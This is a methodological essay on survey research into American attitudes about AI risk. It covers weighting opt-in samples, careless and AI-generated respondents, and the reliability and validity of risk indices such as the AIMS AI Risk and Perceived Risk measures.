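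Pew's February 2026 survey had a larger design effect than AIMS, even though random panels are usually more accurate. Its margin of error was 1.6 points, while an equally weighted sample of the same size (5,119) would have had a margin of 1.37, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. Part of this effect was deliberate, because Pew interviewed extra Asian adults to measure their views more precisely and then reduced their weights.

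Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* compares over 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016 with 24 government benchmarks to test how much weighting helps. The average bias was 8.4 points without weighting and at least 6 with every method Pew tried. In one comparison, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3.

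Pew reduced the average bias by another 1.4 points by adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, to the weighting. More complicated statistical methods never gained more than 0.3 points. A survey about AI might also benefit from weighting on how often people use AI. AIMS asked about this but weighted only on demographics. To weight on AI use, researchers would need a reliable figure for it in the whole population, which could come from a random panel.

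### Multilevel regression and poststratification

For Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific without quotas, which can produce a very unbalanced sample. In Jones's Prolific survey, for example, only 15% of respondents were 55 or older, compared with 39% in the census data that AIMS used. Elsey and Moss corrected their sample with multilevel regression and poststratification, which predicts the answers of each group in the population and then weights them by the group's size.

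The first step is to fit a statistical model of how answers vary with characteristics such as age, education, party and state. Some groups have very few respondents, so the model also uses answers from similar people. If a group contains only two respondents and both expect extinction, the model moves its estimate for the group from 100% towards the average for similar groups.

The second step, poststratification, multiplies each group's predicted agreement by its share of the population. Suppose the four groups in the raking table make up 14%, 16%, 21% and 49% of the population, and the model predicts that 40%, 55%, 35% and 50% of them agree with a statement. The estimate for the whole population is

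0.14 × 40 + 0.16 × 55 + 0.21 × 35 + 0.49 × 50 = 46.25%.

With the same levels of agreement, the unweighted sample would have given 43.2%.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply to Pew's study of weighting, argues that such methods help mainly by adjusting for more characteristics. But poststratification requires the population share of every combination of those characteristics. The census doesn't record party, so Elsey and Moss had to estimate it from a large election survey. Each question also needs its own model, which is manageable for a short poll but would be a lot of work for the 111 questions in the AIMS supplement.

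Like raking, the method assumes that people in the sample think like people outside it with the same characteristics. Elsey and Moss tested one way this could fail by repeating their analysis with ordinary weights that included internet use. The results barely changed. Where there was a difference, people who used the internet less tended to be more concerned about AI, so an online sample might slightly understate concern. The test couldn't include people who never go online, about 7% of US adults.

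### Careless and false answers

Weighting can't help if people don't answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a November 2024 Pew survey that asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four questions to which practically everyone should answer no. 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% that they used an invented social media site. In all, 18% said yes to at least one.

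Such people distort rare answers much more than common ones. Suppose 5% of a sample answers carelessly and 80% of those people say yes to any question. Then

reported share = 0.95 × true share + 0.05 × 80%,

where the true share is the percentage of sincere respondents who say yes.

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 51.5% |
| 72% | 72.4% |

The careless respondents make the 1% answer look five times as common as it is, but they hardly change the 72% answer, because they say yes to it almost as often as everyone else. In a real case, an opt-in poll in December 2023 found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth." Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3% agreed when Pew asked its random panel the same question. An opt-in poll's estimate of the share of people who are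 almost certain of extinction therefore needs more caution than its estimate of the share who are somewhat concerned.

Estimates of how common an opinion is can also be wrong if enough respondents are careless. If 18% of AIMS respondents had been careless and 80% of those had agreed with the extinction item, agreement among the rest would have been about 41%, compared with 47.9% in the whole sample. The true effect was probably smaller, because AIMS removed some careless respondents and Mercer's 18% comes from a sample before any screening.

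Removing the people who failed Mercer's trap questions worked fairly well, cutting the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions from 7% of the sample to 1%. Pew also tried keeping only people whose names and addresses matched voter records, but this raised the share to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, and some careless ones had given details that matched.

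AIMS had an attention check midway through, and the survey software removed anyone who failed it. People who agree with everything would still have passed, as would one in seven people answering at random if the check had the same seven choices as the other items.

Claiming to have heard of the supplement's invented names ("Talos Systems", "Amari" and "a singular classifier") is weaker evidence of carelessness than claiming to have visited space, because someone could honestly think they had heard of Talos Systems, and the survey counted "probably yes" as a yes. But answers about invented names can help correct the figures for how many people had heard of real companies. If 40% say they know a real company and 15% say they know an invented one, and 15% of people who don't know the real company also claim to know it, the true share is (40 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15), or about 29%.

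### AI programs that take surveys

Standard attention checks do little to keep AI-generated responses out of a survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI program that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks. This shows that a program can appear to be a careful respondent, but not how many real survey responses come from such programs.

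Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an autonomous program can complete a survey much more easily than it can join a panel and take part repeatedly without the company noticing. They also distinguish such programs from people who use AI to help write their answers. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in defending online panels, but the distinction is sound because someone who asks a chatbot to write a paragraph may still answer multiple-choice questions honestly.

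Mercer classified 1% of written answers in the November 2024 survey as probably AI-generated. The true share could have been higher, because this counts only answers with an obvious AI style. The AIMS supplement dates from mid-2023, when programs that could complete a whole survey were much less capable, so careless people were probably a bigger problem for it than AI. AI has improved a great deal since both surveys, which leaves the opt-in polls of 2026 more exposed to AI-generated answers.

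Random panels are safer mainly because cheating on them earns little. Pew's *Q&A* estimates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in sites, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22.

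## Combining the answers into an index

After weighting the answers, researchers can report each item separately or average several into a composite index. The Sentience Institute did both with the AIMS supplement. Its AI Risk index gives every respondent a score from 1 to 7, but people with very different beliefs about AI can get the same score.

The Sentience Institute says in its report on the 2021 survey that it uses indices because they tend to be more reliable than single items and suit statistical models that predict one attitude from several others. If three near-identical items go into such a model separately, it's hard to determine how much each contributes to the prediction. Averaging also reduces random error. If three answers contain independent errors of about the same size, the error in their average is 1 ÷ √3, or 58%, as large as the error in a single answer.

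### The AI Risk index

Confidence in human control counts as low perceived risk, so before averaging, researchers reverse the control item by subtracting each answer from 8. "Strongly agree" (7) becomes 1, "strongly disagree" (1) becomes 7, and "no opinion" (4) stays the same. The score is then

AI Risk = [(8 − control) + extinction + safety] ÷ 3.

| Respondent | Control | Control, reversed | Extinction | Safety | AI Risk |
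|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |

Respondent A thinks humanity will be able to control powerful AI, doubts that AI will cause extinction, and strongly agrees that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. Respondent B expects control to fail, has no opinion on extinction, and doesn't think AI safety is especially important. Both score 4.0, as would someone with no opinion on any of the three items. In all, 37 of the 343 possible combinations of answers give this score.

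Scores at the ends of the scale are much easier to interpret, because only one combination of answers gives a 7.0 and only one gives a 1.0. But a group average near 4 could mean that most people are undecided, that they are split between optimists and pessimists, or that many of them resemble Respondent A.

Including a reversed item partly cancels out acquiescence. Someone who chooses "agree" (6) on everything scores (2 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4.67, but would score 6.0 if none of the three items were reversed. To cancel acquiescence completely, an index needs as many reversed items as unreversed ones.

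### A different risk index from the same answers

Bullock and colleagues built a different index, Perceived Risk, from the same survey. They kept the extinction item, dropped the control and safety items, and added three statements that "robots/AIs may be harmful" to the respondent personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations of people. They adapted these three harm items from an earlier index of the risks people see in climate change. The Sentience Institute averages the same three items, without the extinction item, into an index called Perceived Threat.

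Extinction therefore makes up only a quarter of the Perceived Risk index, and the two risk indices can rank people in opposite orders. This could happen if one person worries about fraud and biased software but not about extinction, while another expects AI to wipe out humanity in the distant future but to do little harm before then.

| Answers and scores | Worried about fraud | Expects distant extinction |
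|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 2 |
| Extinction | 2 | 6 |
| Safety | 7 | 7 |
| Harm to me | 6 | 2 |
| Harm to people in the USA | 6 | 3 |
| Harm to future generations | 6 | 6 |
| **AI Risk index** | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| **Perceived Risk index** | 5.00 | 4.25 |

The choice of items also affects how worried the public seems to be. The extinction item averaged 3.86, slightly on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. The harm items averaged 4.39, 4.94 and 5.07, probably in part because it is easier to agree that AI "may be" harmful than that it is "likely" to kill everyone. The Perceived Risk index averaged 4.56, on the "agree" side. When Bullock and colleagues report "a high degree of AI risk perception", they are mainly describing beliefs about harm in general.

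Bullock and colleagues do measure beliefs about control, but as part of trust. Their industry-trust index averages how much people trust AI companies, whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust an AI's creators to be able to control all versions of it. A person who doubts that anyone can control AI will therefore tend to score high on risk in the Sentience Institute's index and low on trust in this one.

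Both choices are defensible, because doubts about control are a reason to see AI as risky and to distrust the companies that make it. But people who score higher on the industry-trust index would probably score lower on the AI Risk index, partly because both indices include beliefs about control. Perceived Risk avoids this problem because it has no control item.

Bullock and colleagues had similar doubts about their index of trust in government. Two of its three items ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules. Someone could believe both without trusting governments, so the researchers repeated their analysis with only the direct question about trust. They didn't do the same for industry trust, although its question about creators' control raises the same doubt.

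### Cronbach's alpha

The usual check on an index is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people's answers to its items vary together. If an index averages *k* items,

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × [1 − (sum of the items' variances) ÷ (*k*² × variance of the index)].

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the items are unrelated, high answers on some tend to cancel out low answers on others, so people's averages lie close together and the index has a small variance. Alpha is then 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, nothing cancels out and alpha is 1.

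Bullock and colleagues publish the figures needed to check the alpha of the Perceived Risk index. The items' standard deviations are 2.03 for extinction and 1.93, 1.80 and 1.75 for the three kinds of harm, and the index's is 1.62. The items' variances add up to

2.03² + 1.93² + 1.80² + 1.75² = 14.15,

and 4² × 1.62² is 41.99. Alpha is therefore

4 ÷ 3 × (1 − 14.15 ÷ 41.99) = 0.88,

which matches the published value. If the four items had been unrelated, the index would have had a standard deviation of only 0.94. If they had moved together perfectly, it would have been 1.88. The actual figure of 1.62 is much nearer the top of this range, and it implies an average correlation of about 0.66 between pairs of items.

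An alpha of 0.88 is high, but some of the consistency comes from overlap between items, which raises alpha without adding much information. The three harm items differ only in who might be harmed, and some answers follow logically from others. Respondents were US adults, so anyone who thinks AI may harm them personally should also think it may harm people in the USA. Anyone who expects human extinction should usually expect harm to future generations.

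Acquiescence also raises alpha, because all four statements are worded in the same direction. The effect is probably modest. If the items were otherwise unrelated, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, but 7.5% of people chose "agree" on all of them, alpha would be about 0.23. In the AI Risk index, where one item is reversed, the same people would make alpha slightly negative.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is *r* and their variances are equal,

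alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

If the average correlation between items is 0.3, three items have an alpha of 0.56 and ten items have an alpha of 0.81. A short index can therefore have a lower alpha than a long one even if its items are just as closely related.

### Is the AI Risk index consistent?

The Sentience Institute's report on the supplement defines the AI Risk index but gives no alpha for it, and no published value is known. Anthis and colleagues report agreement with each of the three items without combining them into an index. By the formula above, the index would reach an alpha of 0.6, the level that Bullock and colleagues use as a guide, if the average correlation between its items were at least 0.33 once the control item is reversed. The index would need an average correlation of about 0.71 to match the Perceived Risk index's alpha of 0.88.

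The published percentages can't show whether the index is consistent. At least 29.6% of people agreed with both the control item and the safety item, but that doesn't prove the index inconsistent, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. Someone only slightly worried about AI might call its safety important and still expect humanity to stay in control, while a more worried person would also doubt that humanity will stay in control. The table below shows one way to divide people with opinions into four groups, from the least to the most worried, that exactly reproduces the published percentages.

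| Share of people | Safety item | Extinction item | Control item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| 24.5% | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 5.1% | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| 42.8% | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

If opinion divided this way, all three items would reflect a single attitude. Alpha would be 0.87 with each answer counted as agree or disagree and the control item reversed. The 29.6% who agreed with both the control item and the safety item would be in the middle of the scale, and their answers would not contradict each other.

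The same percentages could also occur if the three answers were unrelated, in which case alpha would be 0. The share agreeing with both the control item and the safety item would then be 57.2% × 72.4%, or 41.4%. The closer the actual share agreeing with both is to 29.6%, the better the case for putting those two items in the same index.

Finding out would take a few minutes, because the Sentience Institute has published the data and its analysis code. The analyst would first have to reverse the control item. In the four-group example, skipping this step would turn an alpha of 0.87 into −2.27. A negative alpha usually means that someone has made this mistake, but it can also mean that the items are negatively correlated even when coded correctly.

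### Factor checks

A high alpha doesn't show that an index measures only one thing. Suppose an index has six items, three on extinction and three on jobs. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.8, and items on different subjects are uncorrelated. Alpha is still 0.74, even though you can't predict someone's views on jobs from their views on extinction.

Factor analysis can detect such a split by searching for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among the items. The Sentience Institute used it on 14 questions about the abilities of large language models, including thinking analytically, having feelings and seeking power. Two common measures of how well the factors fit the data are the Tucker-Lewis index, which should be at least 0.90, and the root-mean-square error of approximation, which should be no more than 0.08.

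| Number of factors | Tucker-Lewis index | Error of approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.060 |

People seemed to distinguish between three groups of abilities: thinking and getting on with humans, directing oneself, and having feelings. But the institute also averaged all 14 answers into one index of how much mind people see in language models. On this index, someone who thinks chatbots are friendly and rational can get the same score as someone who thinks they are emotional and power-hungry.

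The same test wouldn't work on the AI Risk index, because its three items have only three correlations between them. A one-factor model has three unknowns, one for each item, so it can nearly always fit those correlations perfectly, whether or not the items reflect one attitude. The test would need at least four items to be informative.

Bullock and colleagues used a simpler check called the Kaiser criterion, which keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of the items' total variance it accounts for, where 1 is the variance of a single item. In the standard version, called principal component analysis, the first eigenvalue is above 1 whenever the items are correlated at all, so the important result is whether the second is also above 1.

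For the Perceived Risk index, the first factor accounts for 76% of the variance of four items, which gives it an eigenvalue of about 3.04. That leaves 0.96 for all the other factors, so no second factor can have an eigenvalue above 1. The same is true for industry trust, where 0.93 is left over. For government trust, the first factor accounts for only 59% of the variance of three items, which leaves 1.23. A second factor could therefore exceed 1, which would fit the doubt about whether trusting governments and believing in their power are the same thing.

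Bullock and colleagues also report eigenvalues from a stricter method that counts only the variance items share. The eigenvalue is 2.66 for Perceived Risk and 1.07 for government trust, which barely passes. They conclude that most of their indices have "content validity", meaning that the items properly cover the subject, but correlations can't establish this. For example, four items on the harm AI might do to jobs could pass all these checks and still be a poor measure of the risk of extinction.

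Bullock and colleagues ran one more check because people answered all the questions in a single survey. A respondent's mood or habit of agreeing can make unrelated answers look related. If this were the main reason for the correlations, one factor should account for most of the variance across all the variables. It accounted for 37%, below the usual threshold of 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule the problem out, and a habit of agreeing could still raise individual alphas.

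### Checking the published figures

Readers can also check an index's mean without the raw data, because if the index is an average of its items, its mean is the average of the items' means. The table compares the published figures for six indices from Bullock and colleagues with figures recalculated from the items in each index. Two of the indices measure support for slowing down AI and for banning some kinds of it.

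| Index | Recalculated mean | Published mean | Recalculated alpha | Published alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Risk | 4.565 | 4.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Government trust | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Industry trust | 3.82 | 3.34 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust in AI | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Support for slowdown | 4.79 | 4.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Support for bans | 4.71 | 4.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The small difference in the alpha for trust in AI is due to rounding. The researchers must have reversed the item opposing regulation, because the mean of the slowdown index matches only if that item's 3.40 becomes 4.60.

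The only real mismatch is the mean for industry trust. It comes from the 4.84 listed for creators' control, which looks like a copy of the mean for governments' power to regulate AI. The government-trust index is correct when calculated with 4.84, so the figure probably belongs to the government item.

The Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety: AIMS 2023 and 2021 Summary* supports this explanation. It reports that 27% trusted creators to control their AI, 27% were not sure and 26% did not. These shares add up to only 80%, so the 26% is probably a misprint for 46%. With that correction, the question's mean is

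4 + 3 × (0.27 − 0.46) = 3.43,

very close to the 3.41 needed to produce the published index mean. Two misprints in different documents thus become consistent with each other once corrected.

Both rows also have the same standard deviation, 2.47, which could have been copied too. But the corrected shares imply a standard deviation of 2.50, so a copied value would barely change the alpha. The published mean and alpha of the index both fit the corrected answers, which suggests that the mistake is only in the table and didn't affect the researchers' models. The table comes from a preprint, which carries a warning that it may not exactly match the final version. Bullock and colleagues published the final version open access in *Public Performance & Management Review*, where readers can check the mean for creators' control before quoting it.

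### Signs of one attitude or parts of a checklist

A low alpha would be a problem for the AI Risk index if the index is meant to measure one underlying thing, but not if it is meant to cover several different things. The first kind of index is like the average of three thermometers in the same room. The readings should agree closely, and if one thermometer breaks, the other two still measure the temperature. The second kind is like a fire-safety checklist for a house. A smoke alarm, a fire extinguisher and a clear exit all make a house safer, but a house with one doesn't necessarily have the others. The parts of a checklist therefore don't need to correlate, and removing one changes what the checklist covers.

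The Sentience Institute presents the AI Risk index as a measure of perceived existential risk, which suggests that the three items reflect one attitude. If they do, removing any one of them should leave a rougher measure of the same attitude. This is plausible for the harm items in the Perceived Risk index. But without the extinction item, the AI Risk index would cover only beliefs about control and the importance of safety, and few people would call that a measure of existential risk.

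The index could instead be a checklist of beliefs that make someone likely to see AI as an urgent problem. Low correlations would then be acceptable, but the researchers would need to explain why these three beliefs belong on the list and others, such as the danger of terrorists using AI, don't. They would also need to explain why they average the answers. The case for acting on a danger usually depends on its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, so if either is zero, the result is zero. But in an average, a high answer on one item can make up for a low answer on another.

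For example, someone who is certain that humanity will control AI and that AI won't cause extinction, but strongly agrees that AI safety is important, scores (1 + 1 + 7) ÷ 3 = 3.0. Someone who somewhat agrees about control (5, reversed to 3), somewhat disagrees about extinction (3) and disagrees about safety (2) scores (3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.67. The first person therefore ranks as seeing more existential risk, although the second is less sure that humanity will survive.

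### What equal weights assume

A plain average gives every item the same weight. Moving from "disagree" to "somewhat disagree" on extinction raises the AI Risk score by a third of a point, and so does moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" on the importance of safety. There is no obvious reason to count these changes equally. Counting one item twice, and dividing by four instead of three, would separate the two respondents who tied at 4.0.

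| Item counted twice | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Control | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Extinction | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Safety | 4.75 | 3.50 |

Respondent B gets the higher risk score if the control or extinction item counts double, and Respondent A does if the safety item counts double. There is a good case for giving the extinction item extra weight in an index meant to measure existential risk, but other researchers could dispute any particular weight. Using equal weights by default at least makes it harder to choose the weights that give the most striking result.

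Items with equal weights can still have unequal influence on how people's scores differ. An item that nearly everyone answers the same way raises or lowers all scores by about the same amount, so the differences come mostly from items with widely spread answers. In the industry-trust index, people rated their trust in companies from 1 to 7. The two questions about creators allowed only yes, no or not sure, and most people's answers were scored as 1 or 7, which spread them more widely. The company rating therefore accounts for only about 20% of the items' combined variance, although it has a third of the weight.

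Before averaging the items, researchers can standardize each one by subtracting its mean from every answer and dividing the result by the item's standard deviation, so that all the items have the same spread. But a person's score then depends on how everyone else answered, so someone who gave identical answers in two surveys could get a different score in each.

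## Checking what the index measures

An index is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An index with a high alpha and sensible weights can still be invalid. No single statistic can show that an index is valid, so researchers use several tests that an invalid index would probably fail.

*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and Trafton, 2025) reports four studies testing a 12-item measure of how dangerous people think a robot is. Factor analysis sorted the items into four groups: feelings, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. The scale predicted other data better than an older scale of perceived safety did. When people met a robot in person, the scores they gave it also changed with its speed, as earlier research had suggested. Nobody is known to have tested the AI Risk index this thoroughly, but the AIMS supplement allows some of the same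 checks.

### Whether the three items belong together

If the AI Risk index measures a single attitude, people who agree with the extinction item should tend to agree with the safety item and disagree with the control item. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. Pauketat and colleagues published correlations among their indices, but not among the three items in the AI Risk index.

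The published percentages do set limits. If each answer counts simply as agreement or disagreement, and the same people gave an opinion on both items,

correlation = (share agreeing with both − *a* × *b*) ÷ √[*a* × (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *b*)],

where *a* and *b* are the shares agreeing with each item. For the control and extinction items, the share agreeing with both could be anything from 5.1% to 47.9%, so the correlation could be anything from −0.90 to 0.83.

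| Pair of items | Lowest possible correlation | Highest possible correlation | Expected if they reflect one attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and extinction | −0.90 | 0.83 | Negative |
| Control and safety | −0.53 | 0.71 | Negative |
| Extinction and safety | −0.64 | 0.59 | Positive |

The percentages could therefore come from a very good index or a useless one. The Sentience Institute's public dataset contains the individual answers needed to determine how good the index is.

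Even the exact correlations wouldn't show why some people agreed with both the control item and the extinction item. They may have contradicted themselves without noticing, agreed out of habit, or expected humans to control AI and use it to kill everyone. People who agree out of habit should also have agreed with both of the supplement's opposite statements on regulation, which the data could show. But the supplement has no question about people misusing AI, so it can't identify those who had misuse in mind. The best way to find them would be to ask people who agreed with both items why they did.

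Rethink Priorities collected explanations from people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement. One person thought the greater danger was governments using AI "on their own people". Many of those who said humans would control AI thought this was true by definition, because people program it. One didn't see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". A smaller number thought control was possible because people could and would regulate AI.

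Someone who expects AI to stay under control automatically has little reason to consider AI safety important, while someone who thinks control depends on good rules has a strong reason to. If a sample contains both kinds of people, their answers could cancel out and leave almost no correlation between the control and safety items, even though everyone answered consistently. The low correlation would then be a fault of the control item, which doesn't distinguish the two beliefs.

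### Relations with other attitudes

A valid index should also correlate with attitudes that are, in theory, related to what it measures. Pauketat and colleagues found that the AI Risk index correlated positively with seeing AI as a threat and with supporting bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. All three indices correlated negatively with trust in AI, positive emotions towards it, concern for how people treat it, and the belief that language models have minds.

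This is roughly what a measure of perceived danger should do. The risk indices also weren't related to every opinion about AI, which is reassuring. The belief that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear relationship with either perceived risk or moral concern. Agreement that "Reality matches science fiction" correlated only weakly with perceived risk, and more strongly with trust and positive emotions, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from films.

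However, an index can pass this test even if only one of its items works. Suppose the three items are unrelated and equally spread, and only the extinction item correlates with support for bans, at 0.5. The whole index would then correlate with support for bans at

0.5 ÷ √3 = 0.29.

The Sentience Institute cites a traditional guide that calls a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. It also cites a newer guide, based on preregistered studies, that puts these levels at 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41. A correlation of 0.29 would be close to medium by the traditional guide and above medium by the newer one, even if the control and safety items had added only noise. Reporting each item's correlations separately would show this.

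Bullock and colleagues report exact correlations for their Perceived Risk index, which averages the extinction item with three items on harm. Random errors in people's answers make such correlations weaker than the true relationships between attitudes. A standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two indices' alphas.

| Perceived Risk index and… | Correlation | Corrected for random error |
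|---|---|---|
| Support for bans | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Support for slowdown | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Trust in AI | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| Industry trust | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| Government trust | −0.12 | −0.16 |

Bullock and colleagues take a correlation of 0.90 or more as a sign that two indices measure the same thing. The correlation between perceived risk and support for bans is below 0.90 even after the correction, so the two are distinguishable by this standard.

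The Perceived Risk index correlates negatively with trust in AI, which is good evidence that it measures more than a habit of agreeing. People respond to both the index items and the trust items, such as "I trust chatbots", by agreeing or disagreeing, so habitual agreement would make this correlation more positive. Habitual agreement would also strengthen the index's 0.64 correlation with support for bans, but probably not by much. If 7.5% of people chose "agree" on every item, a rough estimate from the answers on regulation, this would account for about 0.06 of the 0.64.

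The same correlations cast doubt on the government-trust index. The direct question about trusting governments correlates at 0.64 with this index, which includes it, but at 0.68 with the industry-trust index, which doesn't. Because the government-trust index is an average that includes the question, the two would correlate at about 0.50 even if the question had nothing in common with the other two items, given how widely the answers to all three spread. One probable reason for the higher correlation with industry trust is that people rated governments and companies with the same question and sliding scale. Another is that the other two items in the government-trust index are about governments' power, not trust.

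### Predicting support for regulation

People who see AI as dangerous should be more willing to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues tested this with regression, which estimates how strongly each of several characteristics predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcomes were support for slowing down AI development and support for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems, and sentience in AIs.

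The researchers added the predictors in three steps. Each percentage in the table is the share of the variance in people's answers that the predictors account for. The last row comes from squaring the correlations in the previous table, not from one of the researchers' models.

| Predictors | Support for slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
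| The same, plus trust | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus trust and Perceived Risk | 46% | 46% |
| Perceived Risk alone | 36% | 41% |

In the full model, people who scored one standard deviation higher on Perceived Risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing down AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. On the seven-point scales, one standard deviation of Perceived Risk was 1.62 points, and that difference went with about 0.76 more points of support for a slowdown and 0.96 more for bans.

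Perceived risk by itself explains 36% of the variance in attitudes toward a slowdown and 41% toward bans. When it enters the model after the other predictors, it adds 18 and 26 percentage points. The figures differ because people who see more risk also tend to trust AI and its makers less, and the model attributes the variance these predictors share to whichever enters first. Even the lower figures are large for survey research on attitudes.

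Adding perceived risk also changed the results for trust. Before that step, people who trusted the AI industry more were less likely to support bans (a coefficient of −0.11). Afterwards, the coefficient was 0.05, and its difference from zero could be due to chance. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies matters mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. It could equally be that people trust companies less because they already think the companies' products are dangerous.

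In another Rethink Priorities poll, people's views on whether AI would do more good than harm were also associated with their support for regulating AI and for pausing research on it.

None of this validates the AI Risk index, which shares only the extinction item with the Perceived Risk index. Three-quarters of the Perceived Risk index is about harm in general, so it could predict support for regulation entirely because of people worried about fraud, jobs or accidents. Repeating the regression with the extinction item alone would show whether belief in extinction predicts that support. Repeating it with the AI Risk index would be less informative, because calling AI safety one of the world's most important issues is close to calling for action on it.

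### One sitting, similar questions

Each person answered the questions on risk and regulation in the same survey, so mood or a habit of agreeing could have affected both sets of answers and made them correlate. In the full model, people who supported a slowdown more than their other answers predicted also tended to support bans more than predicted, with a correlation of 0.37. Something the predictors don't capture made people favour both policies, which could be a general belief in regulation or a habit in how they answer survey questions.

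Bullock and colleagues' main check on such a bias was the one-factor test, in which a single factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the 50% threshold. A simple calculation shows how much bias could still pass. Their six indices contain 20 items. If a bias made every pair of items correlate at *r*, and nothing else connected them, the largest factor in the simplest version of the test would account for

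(1 + 19 × *r*) ÷ 20

of the variance. A bias strong enough to produce correlations of 0.3 everywhere would give 33.5% and pass easily. The test wouldn't detect the bias until the false correlations reached about 0.47.

The test can also indicate bias where there is none, because items that measure the same attitude should share one large factor. For example, one factor explains 76% of the variance in the four Perceived Risk items. A survey made up entirely of such items would fail the test even without bias.

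The researchers acknowledge that the only real remedy is an independent source of data. For instance, they could ask people about risk in one survey and about regulation a month later. The gap would remove the effect of a passing mood, but not that of a lasting tendency to agree.

A separate objection is that the questions on risk and policy overlap in content. People who want a worldwide ban on sentience in AIs will naturally find it easy to agree that AIs "may be harmful". Bullock and colleagues checked for overlap among their predictors with the variance inflation factor, which is

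1 ÷ (1 − share of a predictor's variance that the other predictors explain).

The average was 1.9, equivalent to a share of about 47%, and no predictor reached the usual limit of 5. But this checks only whether the predictors overlap with each other, not with the policies they are supposed to predict.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments on how people react to autonomous and sentient AI, using the three AIMS harm items (alpha 0.93) and the AIMS supplement's index of support for bans (alpha 0.90). Because one item in that index is about banning sentient AI, which was also a subject of the experiments, the researchers repeated the analysis without it and found consistent results. A similar check would help Bullock and colleagues, who could remove the policy items closest in content to the risk items and see whether the coefficients of 0.49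 and 0.59 hold.

### Cause and effect

Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, but the correlation could also arise in other ways. Someone who wants bans for religious reasons may come to describe AI as dangerous because that argument is more persuasive. Someone who dislikes new technology may both fear AI and want to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues hypothesize that some factors "increase" support, but acknowledge that they couldn't test causal relationships.

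Fear of AI may also affect support for regulation through people's views of existing policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, which included the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers depend directly on which others. If fear affected support for regulation only through people's opinion of existing policy, the diagram would have no direct arrow from fear to support. Once you knew someone's opinion of existing policy, also knowing their fear would not improve your prediction of their support.

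The study found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's AI rules were adequate, and on their politics. The AIMS regressions include political orientation but not whether people think existing rules are adequate, so they can't separate people who see little danger from those who see danger but think the authorities are managing it. The German network doesn't prove causation either, because its arrows come from a single set of interviews and the researchers decided in advance that some could point in only one direction. For example, they allowed no arrow from attitudes to AI to political orientation.

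An experiment can do better by changing how much risk people perceive. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) found, according to SciTechDaily, that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about AI's present harms. This is mildly reassuring for the Perceived Risk index, because an average of extinction and everyday harm would be hard to interpret if more concern about one meant less concern about the other. Testing the regression's causal claim would require showing such warnings to a random half of the sample and then asking everyone about regulation.

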